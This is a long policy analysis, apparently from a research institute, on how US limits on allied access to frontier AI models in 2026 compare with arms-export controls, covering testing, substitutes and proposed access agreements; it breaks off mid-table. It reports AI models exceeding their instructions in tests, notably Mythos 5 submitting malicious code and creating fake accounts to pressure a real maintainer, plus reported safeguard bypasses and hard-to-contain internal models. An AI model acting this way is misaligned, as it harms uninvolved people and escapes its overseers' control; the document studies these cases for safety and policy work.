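The reaction to the June directive was angrier than anything that followed the F-35 rumour. Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman, said the affair "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe could not depend on access that a foreign government could "switch off overnight". GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the directive also superseded an agreement from early June that would have given ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5.

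Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. GMF, a foundation that promotes transatlantic cooperation, found that American and European cyber specialists still trusted one another after years of joint operations. NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, and in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the dispute to barely come up in the official business. Allies were annoyed, but they did not make other cooperation in the alliance conditional on access to the models.

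The directive's effect on spending is harder to determine because many governments were already investing in their own AI. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted about 40 government-backed national AI projects in late 2024 and nearly 130, in more than 50 countries, by January 2026, before the directive was issued. The European Commission had announced its technology sovereignty package only days before the directive. Japan was already planning to spend about a trillion yen over five years on domestic models, and Canada had committed two billion dollars to computing capacity in 2024.

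A few decisions did come in the weeks around the cut-off. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American data company Palantir with a French firm, ChapsVision, and Germany's equivalent also changed supplier. These are the most telling cases, because the agencies moved sensitive work that American software could do. But agencies take months or years to choose such systems, so the directive can at most have confirmed their choices.

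In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a London defence institute. RUSI is cautious about whether such plans will bring real independence. Australia's government has mostly tried to secure better terms from American suppliers.

Surveys taken before the directive show that voters can lose trust in a supplier they depend on without wanting to leave the alliance. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. The Lowy Institute found in the same year that only 36 per cent of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly, 20 points fewer than a year earlier, but 80 per cent still thought the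 alliance important for Australia's security. Governments may be reacting in much the same way.

### Joining Pax Silica during the cut-off

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the supply of minerals, energy, chips and models for AI. Japan, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign. The EU and several European governments joined in the last full week of June 2026, Axios reported, while the United States was still blocking their access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The declaration brought together 24 governments, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*.

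European governments probably saw no contradiction. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, and this one says its members will try to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments had decided to join, work with American companies where they could, and build around them where they could not. Cohere sells to customers who want an alternative to American models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but his account fits what the EU did.

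Chavez thinks Pax Silica could give allies more security than buying American AI packages would. A customer can only ask the supplier to keep its promises, whereas a country that produces essential components can make a cut-off damaging for everyone. This reverse leverage works only for the few countries that make something hard to replace. Most others would need firm assurances against disruption, which the administration had not offered when Chavez wrote in February.

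### Substitutes for a stealth fighter and for a model

Only the United States, China and Russia make stealth fighters, and no NATO government is likely to buy a Chinese or Russian one after seeing the United States remove Turkey from the F-35 program for buying Russian air defenses. European manufacturers offer good but less stealthy aircraft, and their planned successors will not arrive before the mid-2030s. Even the Swedish Gripen, which Saab offered to Canada, has an American engine that Sweden cannot export without American permission. An air force that changes fighters must also retrain its pilots and mechanics and rebuild its stock of parts.

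An ally can replace an AI model far more quickly than a weapons system. A ministry that uses a hosted model can send the same requests to another company's model within days, although it should test the new one before relying on it. The hypothetical customs agency described earlier would need a few months. The ally's loss depends on which substitute it chooses.

A national model gives a government the most control but is the hardest to build. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) lists the obstacles, chiefly getting enough data, computing power, energy and skilled people, and warns that a race for national control would favour military projects over public ones. India has gone further than most countries, with subsidised computing and models for Indian languages, but it still relies on American chips. That dependence is less dangerous than relying on a hosted model, because chips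 already in the data centre keep working if Washington stops selling new ones, much as a delivered jet does.

Governments can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where nobody can withdraw them. The French company Mistral is Europe's main hope here, but the best open models are Chinese. RUSI notes that Singapore, an F-35 customer, builds its national programme on Alibaba's Qwen models. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open models had less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among its top models. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers looking for good value, so the figures are weak evidence of what defence ministries use. But they show that many people outside government have already found a substitute good enough for their work.

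A Chinese model running on an ally's own machines need not send anything to China, but it could contain flaws or hidden triggers. An ally that used one in a shared military system would also give the United States a reason to stop sharing, as Turkey did when it bought Russian missiles. Chinese models are therefore a realistic alternative to American ones for a bank or a university, but a poor one for an intelligence service.

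How much leverage the United States keeps over an ally depends on the task. GMF reports that the best Chinese models do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. For ordinary work, an ally can do without any one American model. But a defender who wants to find flaws before the most capable attackers do may have no equal substitute for Mythos 5, much like an air force that needs stealth. Chicago Policy Review argues that American leverage also depends on allies finding the terms credible. A cut-off immediately damages that credibility.

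The ease of switching models might nevertheless be better for the alliance than for the American companies. An ally can use an American model every day and keep a French or open one in reserve, so it does not have to choose sides, whereas a country that buys a different fighter is committed to it for 30 years. ECFR's *Code, clouds, satellite* goes further and proposes that Europe keep control of its military software and networks while continuing to import weapons. That division makes sense if software is easier than weapons to replace and easier for a foreign supplier to switch off. An ally would still want to test its reserve model regularly to find its weaknesses before an emergency.

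### When the supplier is a company

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, and the developers of frontier AI models are private companies, but they depend on foreign customers in different ways. Lockheed's main customer is the Pentagon. It made about a quarter of its sales abroad in 2024, almost all to governments that Washington had approved. AI developers sell directly to the public and to firms in most of the world. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude took place outside the United States. That figure measures use rather than revenue, much of which comes from American companies. Still, a developer that often lost foreign customers overnight would soon have trouble raising money.

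Anthropic and OpenAI both publicly objected to the restrictions of June 2026, so foreign users have support inside the American debate. Foreign customers can also turn to another American company when one refuses them, as the European Commission did when it took OpenAI's cyber model after Anthropic had refused to provide its own. Lockheed Martin, by contrast, has no competitor that can sell an ally a similar aircraft.

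Competition between American developers does little to help allies when the order comes from Washington, because every developer must obey it. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That promise could help over a period of months, and a judge might block an order quickly, but a lawsuit does not by itself keep a service running until a court acts.

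RUSI points out that developers also gain from being close to the American government. Officials who see a model early may buy it, and trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable. A company negotiating alone, or one the Pentagon has just called a supply-chain risk, is in a weak position to refuse a request to delay a foreign launch. Fried's *Who Governs the Machine?* describes governments and AI companies as rivals for the power to set access rules. They are also each other's customers and partners, and allied governments are usually absent when the two sides settle their disputes.

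A private supplier may also exclude an ally for its own reasons, as Anthropic may have done when it chose the first Glasswing partners. A company can decide that a small country is not worth the legal work, or that a regulator who might fine it should not see its newest model. An arms manufacturer has less freedom to do this once a government sale is agreed, because the US government signs the contract and is accountable to the buyer. An ally that wants dependable access to a model needs commitments from both the developer and Washington, since either can end the service without the other's consent.

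## Does limiting allied access make AI models safer?

The United States lost some goodwill among its allies over the June cut-off. Officials could reasonably accept that loss if keeping foreigners out made a dangerous model harder to misuse, but whether it does depends on the kind of access they refuse. A user sends requests to a hosted model, usually with its safeguards on. A tester does the same for a few weeks, often with the safeguards off, to learn what the model could do if misused and how easily someone could bypass its safeguards. A holder keeps a copy of the weights. The June directive barred foreigners from all three kinds of access, although the dangers differ a great deal.

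### Why fewer users might be safer

Each organisation given access to a model with reduced safeguards adds to the risk that an employee will misuse it or a thief will steal a login. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of such an incident in a year. With 50 organisations, roughly the number in Anthropic's Project Glasswing in its first weeks, the chance of at least one incident is about 40 per cent. With 200, roughly the number after the June invitations, it is about 87 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, but the total risk rises as more organisations get access.

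Giving outsiders a model's weights is riskier still. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, weights included, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not recall those copies, whereas a host can close a stolen account within minutes.

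A short delay can also help defenders. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first, so a few weeks' lead lets companies repair the worst flaws and gives their customers time to install the repairs. White House officials gave a similar reason in September, saying they wanted to secure American systems before companies shared new models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

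These are good reasons to guard the weights and to start with a small group of users, but weaker reasons to choose that group by nationality. The calculation above gives the same result for 150 American organisations as for 150 Japanese ones. On the same assumption, the hundred or so American institutions that regained access to Mythos 5 in June would have had a 63 per cent chance of a leak.

### Why it might not help

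Limits on allied access slow repairs in allied networks, but the effect depends on the software. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Hamburg gets the repair with its next update. The hospital gets no such help with a booking system that a local firm wrote for it, because no American partner has a reason to examine that system, though an attacker might.

Attackers may also find similar abilities elsewhere. In *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, Gold cites a source who said that by late June OpenAI and the administration regarded GPT-5.6 as "on par" with Mythos. That was about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model. An eleven-week head start is useful to a company that repairs its software every month, but a bank with ageing systems may need longer just to test a repair.

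The government's review of new models before release also leaves a gap. It covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). An attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and limits on allied customers do not prevent this.

### The weakness in Fable 5

The June order came after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If Anthropic was right that other models on the market could do the same things, taking Fable 5 offline did very little to hinder attackers. But David Sacks, the former White House adviser, thought the bypass had made a cyber weapon usable.

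Anthropic and officials were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic compared what the method had produced so far, while officials had reason to worry about what a more patient user might get through the same gap. A few sample results cannot show what such a user could get. Testers with the model, the method and some rival models could have made progress on that question within days, but the Commerce Department ordered the cut-off first.

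The classifier that Anthropic then added blocks the technique for American and foreign users alike. The directive may have sped up this fix, since Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry while its newest products were offline. But the ban on foreigners would have done little by itself. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, a criminal in Ohio could have kept exploiting the weaker safeguards while a hospital in Leeds had no access to the model.

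The security experts' open letter against the restrictions suggests that many network defenders thought the cut-off did more harm than good, but it does not measure how much work the cut-off delayed.

The episode also somewhat supports the case for more testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but the released model still had the gap, which a different outside team reported.

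### What Britain's institute had tested

The British government set up AISI in November 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. It assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its work on Anthropic's models in 2026 shows what an allied tester can contribute.

AISI tested Mythos Preview in April and found it more capable than earlier models, according to its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 per cent of expert-level exercises in which a hacker must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that it was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had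 no active defenders, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a company watching for intruders.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts each time, the rise from three to six on the company network could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result on the second network.

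In July, AISI discovered that models had acted against real people who were not involved in its tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attempt caused no real harm. AISI was studying Mythos 5 while the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, so a developer can let an ally test a model without letting that ally's organisations use it.

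Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as real evidence, even when the model's reasoning suggests it thinks the situation is fake.

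Anthropic carried out its own analysis in addition to AISI's. The incident also shows that testing can itself be dangerous. A tester who gives a model hacking tools must be able to contain it, and AISI failed to. AISI has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring.

### The exclusion from Mythos 5.1

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without first giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, although similar American organisations had access (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic limited the model to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still collaborating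 closely with Anthropic (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models (Ruberry 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra that same week, on 3 September, after AISI had tested the model with its cyber classifiers switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

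A possible explanation for Anthropic's decision appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official said the reason was that "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. In June, the same office had joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

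*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days before the Politico report.

The administration soon reversed the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, so developers could again share models with AISI before release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). According to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026), the change also covered Google DeepMind and followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. On 1 December AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so it seems to have regained access to at least one company's newest models.

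| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without British tests | 1 September | By 9 September |
| OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra after British tests | 3 September | By 9 September |
| White House asks that US agencies test first | Unknown | 24 September |
| White House reverses the request | Unknown | 11 October |

The events in the last column may not have happened in the sequence shown. Butcher writes that a White House order in September prompted Anthropic to hold back Mythos 5.1. That is hard to reconcile with a launch on September 1, because tests before release would have taken place in August. The American official's account, in which the policy was older, fits the launch date better. So does Anthropic's announcement, which shows that the company was already discussing foreign access with the government.

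AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is the main difficulty for the official's account. The policy might have let AISI test a model after the Americans had finished, or it might at first have applied only to the Mythos models. The most likely sequence is that Anthropic was already following an American preference, perhaps an informal one, when it launched Mythos 5.1, and that the request Politico described either extended this practice to other models or made it more explicit. Anthropic could still have had its own reasons.

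The exclusion probably did not make Mythos 5.1 safer. Testing by one British institute, AISI, would hardly have spread the model, and American firms used it for almost six weeks before the reported reversal. In July, AISI found that the previous version would attack real people, but it could not check before the launch whether the new version would do the same.

### How buyers test weapons

Weapons buyers usually do some of their own checking. Inspectors compare each aircraft with the contract, and the buyer's military airworthiness authority decides whether its crews may fly it. Britain ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters from Boeing in 1995, but the Ministry of Defence did not secure access to the software code it needed to prove that the cockpit instruments were reliable. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2008 that the helicopters met the contract, but British rules allowed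 them to fly only in clear skies and above 500 feet. As a result, they spent years in storage.

F-35 buyers have less freedom because of American limits on foreign testing, but they can still refuse to accept a faulty jet or to let their pilots fly it. Users of a hosted model have no equivalent point of acceptance, since the developer can change the model the day after a ministry approves it.

Few allies could test every new frontier model anyway. AISI has a large budget and staff whom American companies would like to hire, but most governments will have to rely on somebody else's tests. The United States has the widest access to models. By May 2026, U.S. testers had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

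Civil aviation shows that allies can rely on each other's safety checks, and how that reliance can fail. European regulators used to accept much of the American checking of a new Boeing airliner. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that American regulators had delegated much of that checking to Boeing. European regulators then ran their own test flights before they let the aircraft return to service.

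### What an ally needs to rely on American tests

An ally needs to know how a model was tested, because different methods give different results for the same model. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, the testers switched the safeguards off and warned that the results do not describe the public version. Their practice network had no planted way in, which makes a success more alarming than one on a network with known holes. Another agency might test the same model with safeguards on and find it harmless. An ally that read only the second result would not know what a user could do after getting round the safeguards.

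Allied and American testers could solve much of this by agreeing on common exercises, the number of attempts and whether to leave the safeguards on. That is difficult now because the US government classifies its test of hacking ability, and the wider framework is unpublished.

The ally also needs to see the test results, including the failures, and to know what the testers did not try. In July allied governments had to learn from Anthropic that American testers thought Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. A company has a clear incentive to pass on favorable findings like that one. Some findings, such as a working attack, are too dangerous to publish, but close allies already exchange secrets of that kind through their intelligence services.

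Even a full report on a model is of limited use to an ally running a different version. AISI's tests in April and May gave noticeably different results for two versions that were both called Mythos Preview. An ally that holds the weights can check the file's digital fingerprint to confirm which version it has, but a hosted customer can't do this because it never sees the file.

A customer can do a rougher check by sending the same questions many times and comparing the answers with a trusted record. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) for companies that host Meta's open-weight Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Hosts sometimes compress a model to save money, which can change its answers without any intent to deceive. For a closed model, the developer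 or an official tester would have to supply the reference answers.

Some chips offer stronger proof. They can calculate a fingerprint of the software and weights they have loaded and sign it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The ally checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one the testers recorded. This works only if the ally trusts the chip maker. The fingerprint also has to cover the filters as well as the weights, because a service running a safe model can be dangerous with the filters off.

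### RUSI's access-risk matrix

Developers often don't know how much danger a given kind of access brings, which gives them a practical reason to refuse outside testers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to give independent evaluators sufficient access but does not define "sufficient". Hurel and colleagues try to fill this gap with a framework published for RUSI in May 2026. They held three workshops and consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

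The framework has three levels of access. At the first, the tester can only send requests and read the answers. At the second, the tester also gets some internal information or can retrain the model on new examples. At the third, the tester sees everything, including the weights and training data. A matrix then rates seven more specific types of access as low, medium or high on each of eight risks, such as theft of the model.

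Suppose an independent Dutch laboratory wants to examine a new hacking model before release. It asks to query the model with the safeguards off, and to retrain it to see how easily someone could make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The matrix rates these two kinds of access as follows.

| Risk | Sending requests | Retraining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or copies the model | Medium | Medium |
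| Someone learns how to build a similar one | Low | Not rated |
| Someone alters the model | Not rated | High |
| Someone gets round the safeguards | High | High |
| Someone uses the model to cause harm | Medium | High |
| Sensitive information leaks by accident | Low | Medium |
| Someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access continues after the test ends | Medium | High |

The developer could agree to the first request and apply controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend. It would give the laboratory's staff hardware security keys, log their sessions and set their accounts to expire when the test ends. The contract would require the laboratory to report any dangerous ability it finds within a fixed number of hours.

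The second request needs more care. The developer could let the laboratory retrain a copy of the model in an isolated system on the developer's own computers, then delete the copy. The laboratory would learn whether retraining defeats the safeguards without ever holding the weights. A developer that asked only whether it trusted the Netherlands might have refused both requests or granted both without controls.

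The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They are also rather coarse. Retraining a model through a controlled service gets the same ratings as changing its weights directly, because both are in one row of the matrix. The ratings cover the dangers of access but not its benefits, so a cautious developer could use them to justify refusing almost anyone.

It also has two gaps that matter to allies. First, the framework covers independent evaluators and expressly excludes government bodies, so it would not have applied to AISI's dispute. Second, Hurel and colleagues concentrate on people who abuse access or make mistakes. They mention models that misbehave on their own but do not rate that risk, which materialised in AISI's tests two months after they published.

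### Models that never leave the laboratory

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the companies could fix the problems, while others wanted them to stop training such models. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

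An internal-only model would have no customers, American or foreign, to misuse it, but it also wouldn't help allied hospitals and banks repair their systems. Allied testers might not see it either, because AISI's access depends on a voluntary custom of testing models before release, and a model without a release date might never reach that stage. American officials could have a similar problem, since the June executive order offers them early access before a developer shares a model with others.

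Unlike a stealth fighter, which does nothing until someone flies it, an AI model withheld from allies could still endanger people outside the company. Its developer might use it for research on computers with an internet connection, and AISI has already seen a model attack an outsider during an exercise. A foreign intelligence service might also steal the weights. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian in October that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from doing so.

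A developer could let allied testers examine such a model on its premises, with no copy leaving the building and no foreign customer using it. This would add little to the risks the company already accepted by building the model, and an allied government could learn about a danger to its networks from someone other than the developer.

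## What should an agreement on allied access to AI models say?

The US government has not yet made a binding written commitment to let any ally use, test or keep a frontier model. Researchers and governments proposed several arrangements in 2026. Some would protect an ally from being cut off, while others mainly concern price, sales or safety.

### The proposals on offer

A Chicago Policy Review article proposes that the United States tell its allies what determines the capability they get, when it can restrict that capability, and what protects them from sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with the stronger models would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfer. Arms buyers also accept duties along with the weapon. The article leaves the answers to these three questions to negotiators, who would probably find it hardest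 to agree on when the United States can restrict access.

Merchant, writing from the buyer's side, says Australia should seek the same models that Americans can use, without extra restrictions, and enough American-supplied computing power inside Australia for sensitive work. Australia would negotiate with three parties. The US government would exempt it from export controls on frontier models, as it did for many weapons under AUKUS. Developers would promise timely releases, copies for classified networks and fair terms for Australian firms. Cloud companies would guarantee capacity and prices in exchange for planning approval and grid connections.

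Merchant expects Australia to gain influence by becoming hard to replace, without threatening to withhold anything. For example, it could refine more gallium, a metal used in chips, and raise its projected share of the supply refined outside China from 32 to 55 per cent. It could also host data centres where American companies train models, and specialise in testing models for national-security dangers. She acknowledges that none of these assets gives Australia enough leverage today. Her demand for equal access is also ambitious by the standards of the arms trade, where Congress never let any ally buy the F-22. She warns that the United States made its technology agreement with Britain depend on unrelated trade talks, which let it suspend the agreement as a punishment.

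Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for countries other than the United States and China, sorts the buyer's risks by severity. The supplier may raise prices, ration computing power or cut the buyer off. Being able to change suppliers gives a buyer some protection against high prices, and using data centres in several countries gives it some protection against rationing. To prepare for a cut-off, he recommends a few secure data centres for national-security work and a weaker model from a friendly developer such as Mistral. European allies could keep that model as a joint reserve.

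Leicht's main proposal is "compute for access": long-term agreements, built around data centres and backed by governments, in which a developer serves the buyer's government and sets terms for its companies. This would help a good deal with prices and rationing, but he accepts that no affordable arrangement removes the risk of a cut-off like the one in June.

Leicht also helped to write the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which looks at the same trade from the seller's side. It proposes that the US government organise exporters into groups, use diplomacy to find customers and answer their worries about dependence, and help to finance projects. The government would start with treaty allies and important countries in the Global South, before China can offer them a credible alternative. Allies would get better offers and easier credit,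 but these measures would not stop a later administration from interrupting sales.

Britain, which chairs the G20 in 2027, wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety with four principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

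Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) cautions that the plan needs both the United States and China. A group that includes China and Russia is unlikely to decide which allies get American hacking models. Independent checks could still give a country without access some evidence about the models others have.

| Proposal | Who gains | Who pays | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
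| Chicago Policy Review's framework | Allies get predictable terms; Washington keeps them as customers | Allies, through security duties; Washington, through lost freedom of action | Both governments, if they adopt it |
| Merchant's managed dependence | Australia | Australia, through public investment, land and energy | Washington politically; companies through memoranda and building conditions |
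| Leicht's compute for access | Buyers with data centres to offer; American developers | Buyers, and whoever finances the data centres | Developers, by contract |
| Foundation for American Innovation's export programme | American exporters; buyers short of capital | American taxpayers, if loans fail | Nobody, on continued access |
| Manchester Compact | Countries that cannot test models themselves | Developers, through disclosure and checks | Governments that join, to a degree they have yet to settle |

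None of these would give an allied ministry much to rely on when a model goes offline. A workable agreement could combine the exchange of duties from Chicago Policy Review with the separate commitments by government and company from Merchant. The US government, the allied government and the developer would all have to sign, because either Washington or the developer can end the service alone. The time limits in the clauses below are starting points for negotiation.

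### Entry and permitted uses

The allied government would enrol organisations, and the supplier would assign each one to ordinary hosted models, hosted models with fewer safeguards, or delivered weights. Each level would have published requirements for ownership, security and purpose. An organisation that met the requirements for a higher level could move up, and a refused applicant would learn the reason within 60 days. AUKUS already uses lists of authorised users, and Canada recovered most of its arms exemption in 2001 by tightening its law.

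The supplier's best objection is that a hostile intelligence service could use published criteria to design a front company that passes. The supplier would therefore want to refuse some applicants on secret grounds. The ally would reply that a secret veto makes the criteria meaningless. A fair compromise would let the supplier refuse on secret grounds if it gave its reasons to the allied government's security service.

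Users of the stronger models would name the networks they plan to test. They would need consent before sharing access outside the enrolled organisation, and they could not use the answers to train a rival model. The standard terms of American arms transfers already restrict what arms can be used for, their transfer to others, and "derivatives".

A developer would object that it cannot see where an answer goes after the user receives it. The ally would worry that a broad ban on sharing derivatives could cover everything the model helped to make. A tax office that wrote its software with a model might then need American permission to share that software with a neighbouring country. The clause should therefore cover accounts, weights and models trained to imitate the original. It should not restrict the model's answers, except for working attacks on other people's systems.

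### Monitoring and notice of changes

Anthropic required that customers' data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days so that it could study bypasses. A spy agency would probably refuse that condition, so under the agreement sensitive public bodies would keep their own logs in their own country. The host would receive automatic alerts and could ask the ally to search the logs for a particular pattern and answer within 24 hours. A joint team with clearances from both governments would audit the system every year.

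Some close allies already account for American encryption equipment themselves. If they did the same for AI models, the supplier would rely on each ally to report its own failures, and a ministry worried about embarrassment might not look hard for them. The ally would object that even an alert can reveal which country its spies are working on, so alerts should contain no text from the request to the model.

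The developer would also give six months' notice before retiring a model that enrolled organisations use, and would run the old and new versions together until the retirement date. When American forces stop using a weapon, they normally warn foreign owners and let them place a last order for parts. A developer would object to the cost of keeping old models running. It could change the filters at once to close a security hole, but would have to tell users the same day. The ally would fear that developers could describe almost any change as urgent, so the yearly audit should cover emergency changes too.

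### Suspension, minimum service and restoration

The agreement should specify who can suspend access. For the United States, this could be the Commerce Secretary, acting in writing. The developer could close one account for a breach, but not a whole country's accounts. In an emergency, the Secretary could suspend a model immediately for seven days without proving anything. To extend the suspension, the U.S. government would have to give the ally a written finding that described the danger, rated its severity and explained why a narrower measure would not work. Allied testers could examine the evidence and reply, but the U.S. government would make the final decision.

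Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale that could supply the rating for bypasses. It would score how much more a bypass lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. Government testers should revise the scale because companies are writing it, but it would at least give both sides the same criteria.

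Arms contracts already include the emergency power, since they allow suspension in "unusual and compelling circumstances". The written finding resembles the State Department's mandatory reports to Congress on violations. American officials would object that a finding could expose an informant or a foreign tester could leak the bypass. The ally would object that Washington remains the judge in its own case and could issue a new emergency order every week. A ban on repeating an order without new evidence would help a little.

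If access were suspended, hospitals, power grids and other users listed in the agreement would still be able to use an older model, with computing capacity reserved for them. For secret work, the ally could hold the weights of a less capable model. An arms buyer has this kind of protection automatically, because the United States cannot cancel the sale of a jet it has delivered. The developer would have to set aside chips for the older model and would want the ally to pay for them. The ally would point out that an older model may miss security flaws that an attacker finds with a newer one.

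Each suspension order would list what must happen before the suspension ends. After the company submitted a fix, American testers would have 14 days to accept it or explain what was missing. Allied users would regain access on the same day as American users at the same level. American law similarly lists the steps Turkey must take before it can receive F-35s.

The supplier cannot promise a date for a fix that nobody has found, and the ally would suspect officials of adding conditions as they went along. In June, American testers told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough and asked for more, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). That may have been sound engineering, but allied governments were not present and could not judge.

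### Rights to test, and a time limit

The agreement would give an allied institute each covered model, with and without safeguards, at the same time as American testers, and the two would share their results. Weapons buyers inspect what they buy, and several F-35 users write their own mission data. The supplier has a strong argument for demanding a security inspection of the institute first, because models attacked outsiders while Britain's AISI was testing them. A small ally without an institute could nominate another ally's.

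The agreement would last four years, like an ordinary American arms licence, and the parties would review every six months which models belong at which level. At the two doubling rates that METR measured, models could complete tasks roughly 100 or 4,000 times as long by the end of the term, so no supplier would want to promise today who may use those models. But a hospital that builds its records around a model needs to know that it can keep using the model for more than six months. The review could therefore place new models at a stricter level, but removing a model that allies already used would require a suspension order.

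### 12 to 30 June under the agreement

Suppose the agreement had been in force between the United States, the Netherlands and Anthropic since 1 June, and a Dutch grid operator had enrolled. The operator uses Fable 5 to write office software and Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its control systems.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the bypass on a call with White House officials about something else. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives most of the next day's timings. In its account, officials thought Anthropic did not take the problem seriously, while a source at the company said officials would not explain the threat.

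| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells the Treasury Secretary about the bypass | American and allied testers receive Amazon's report |
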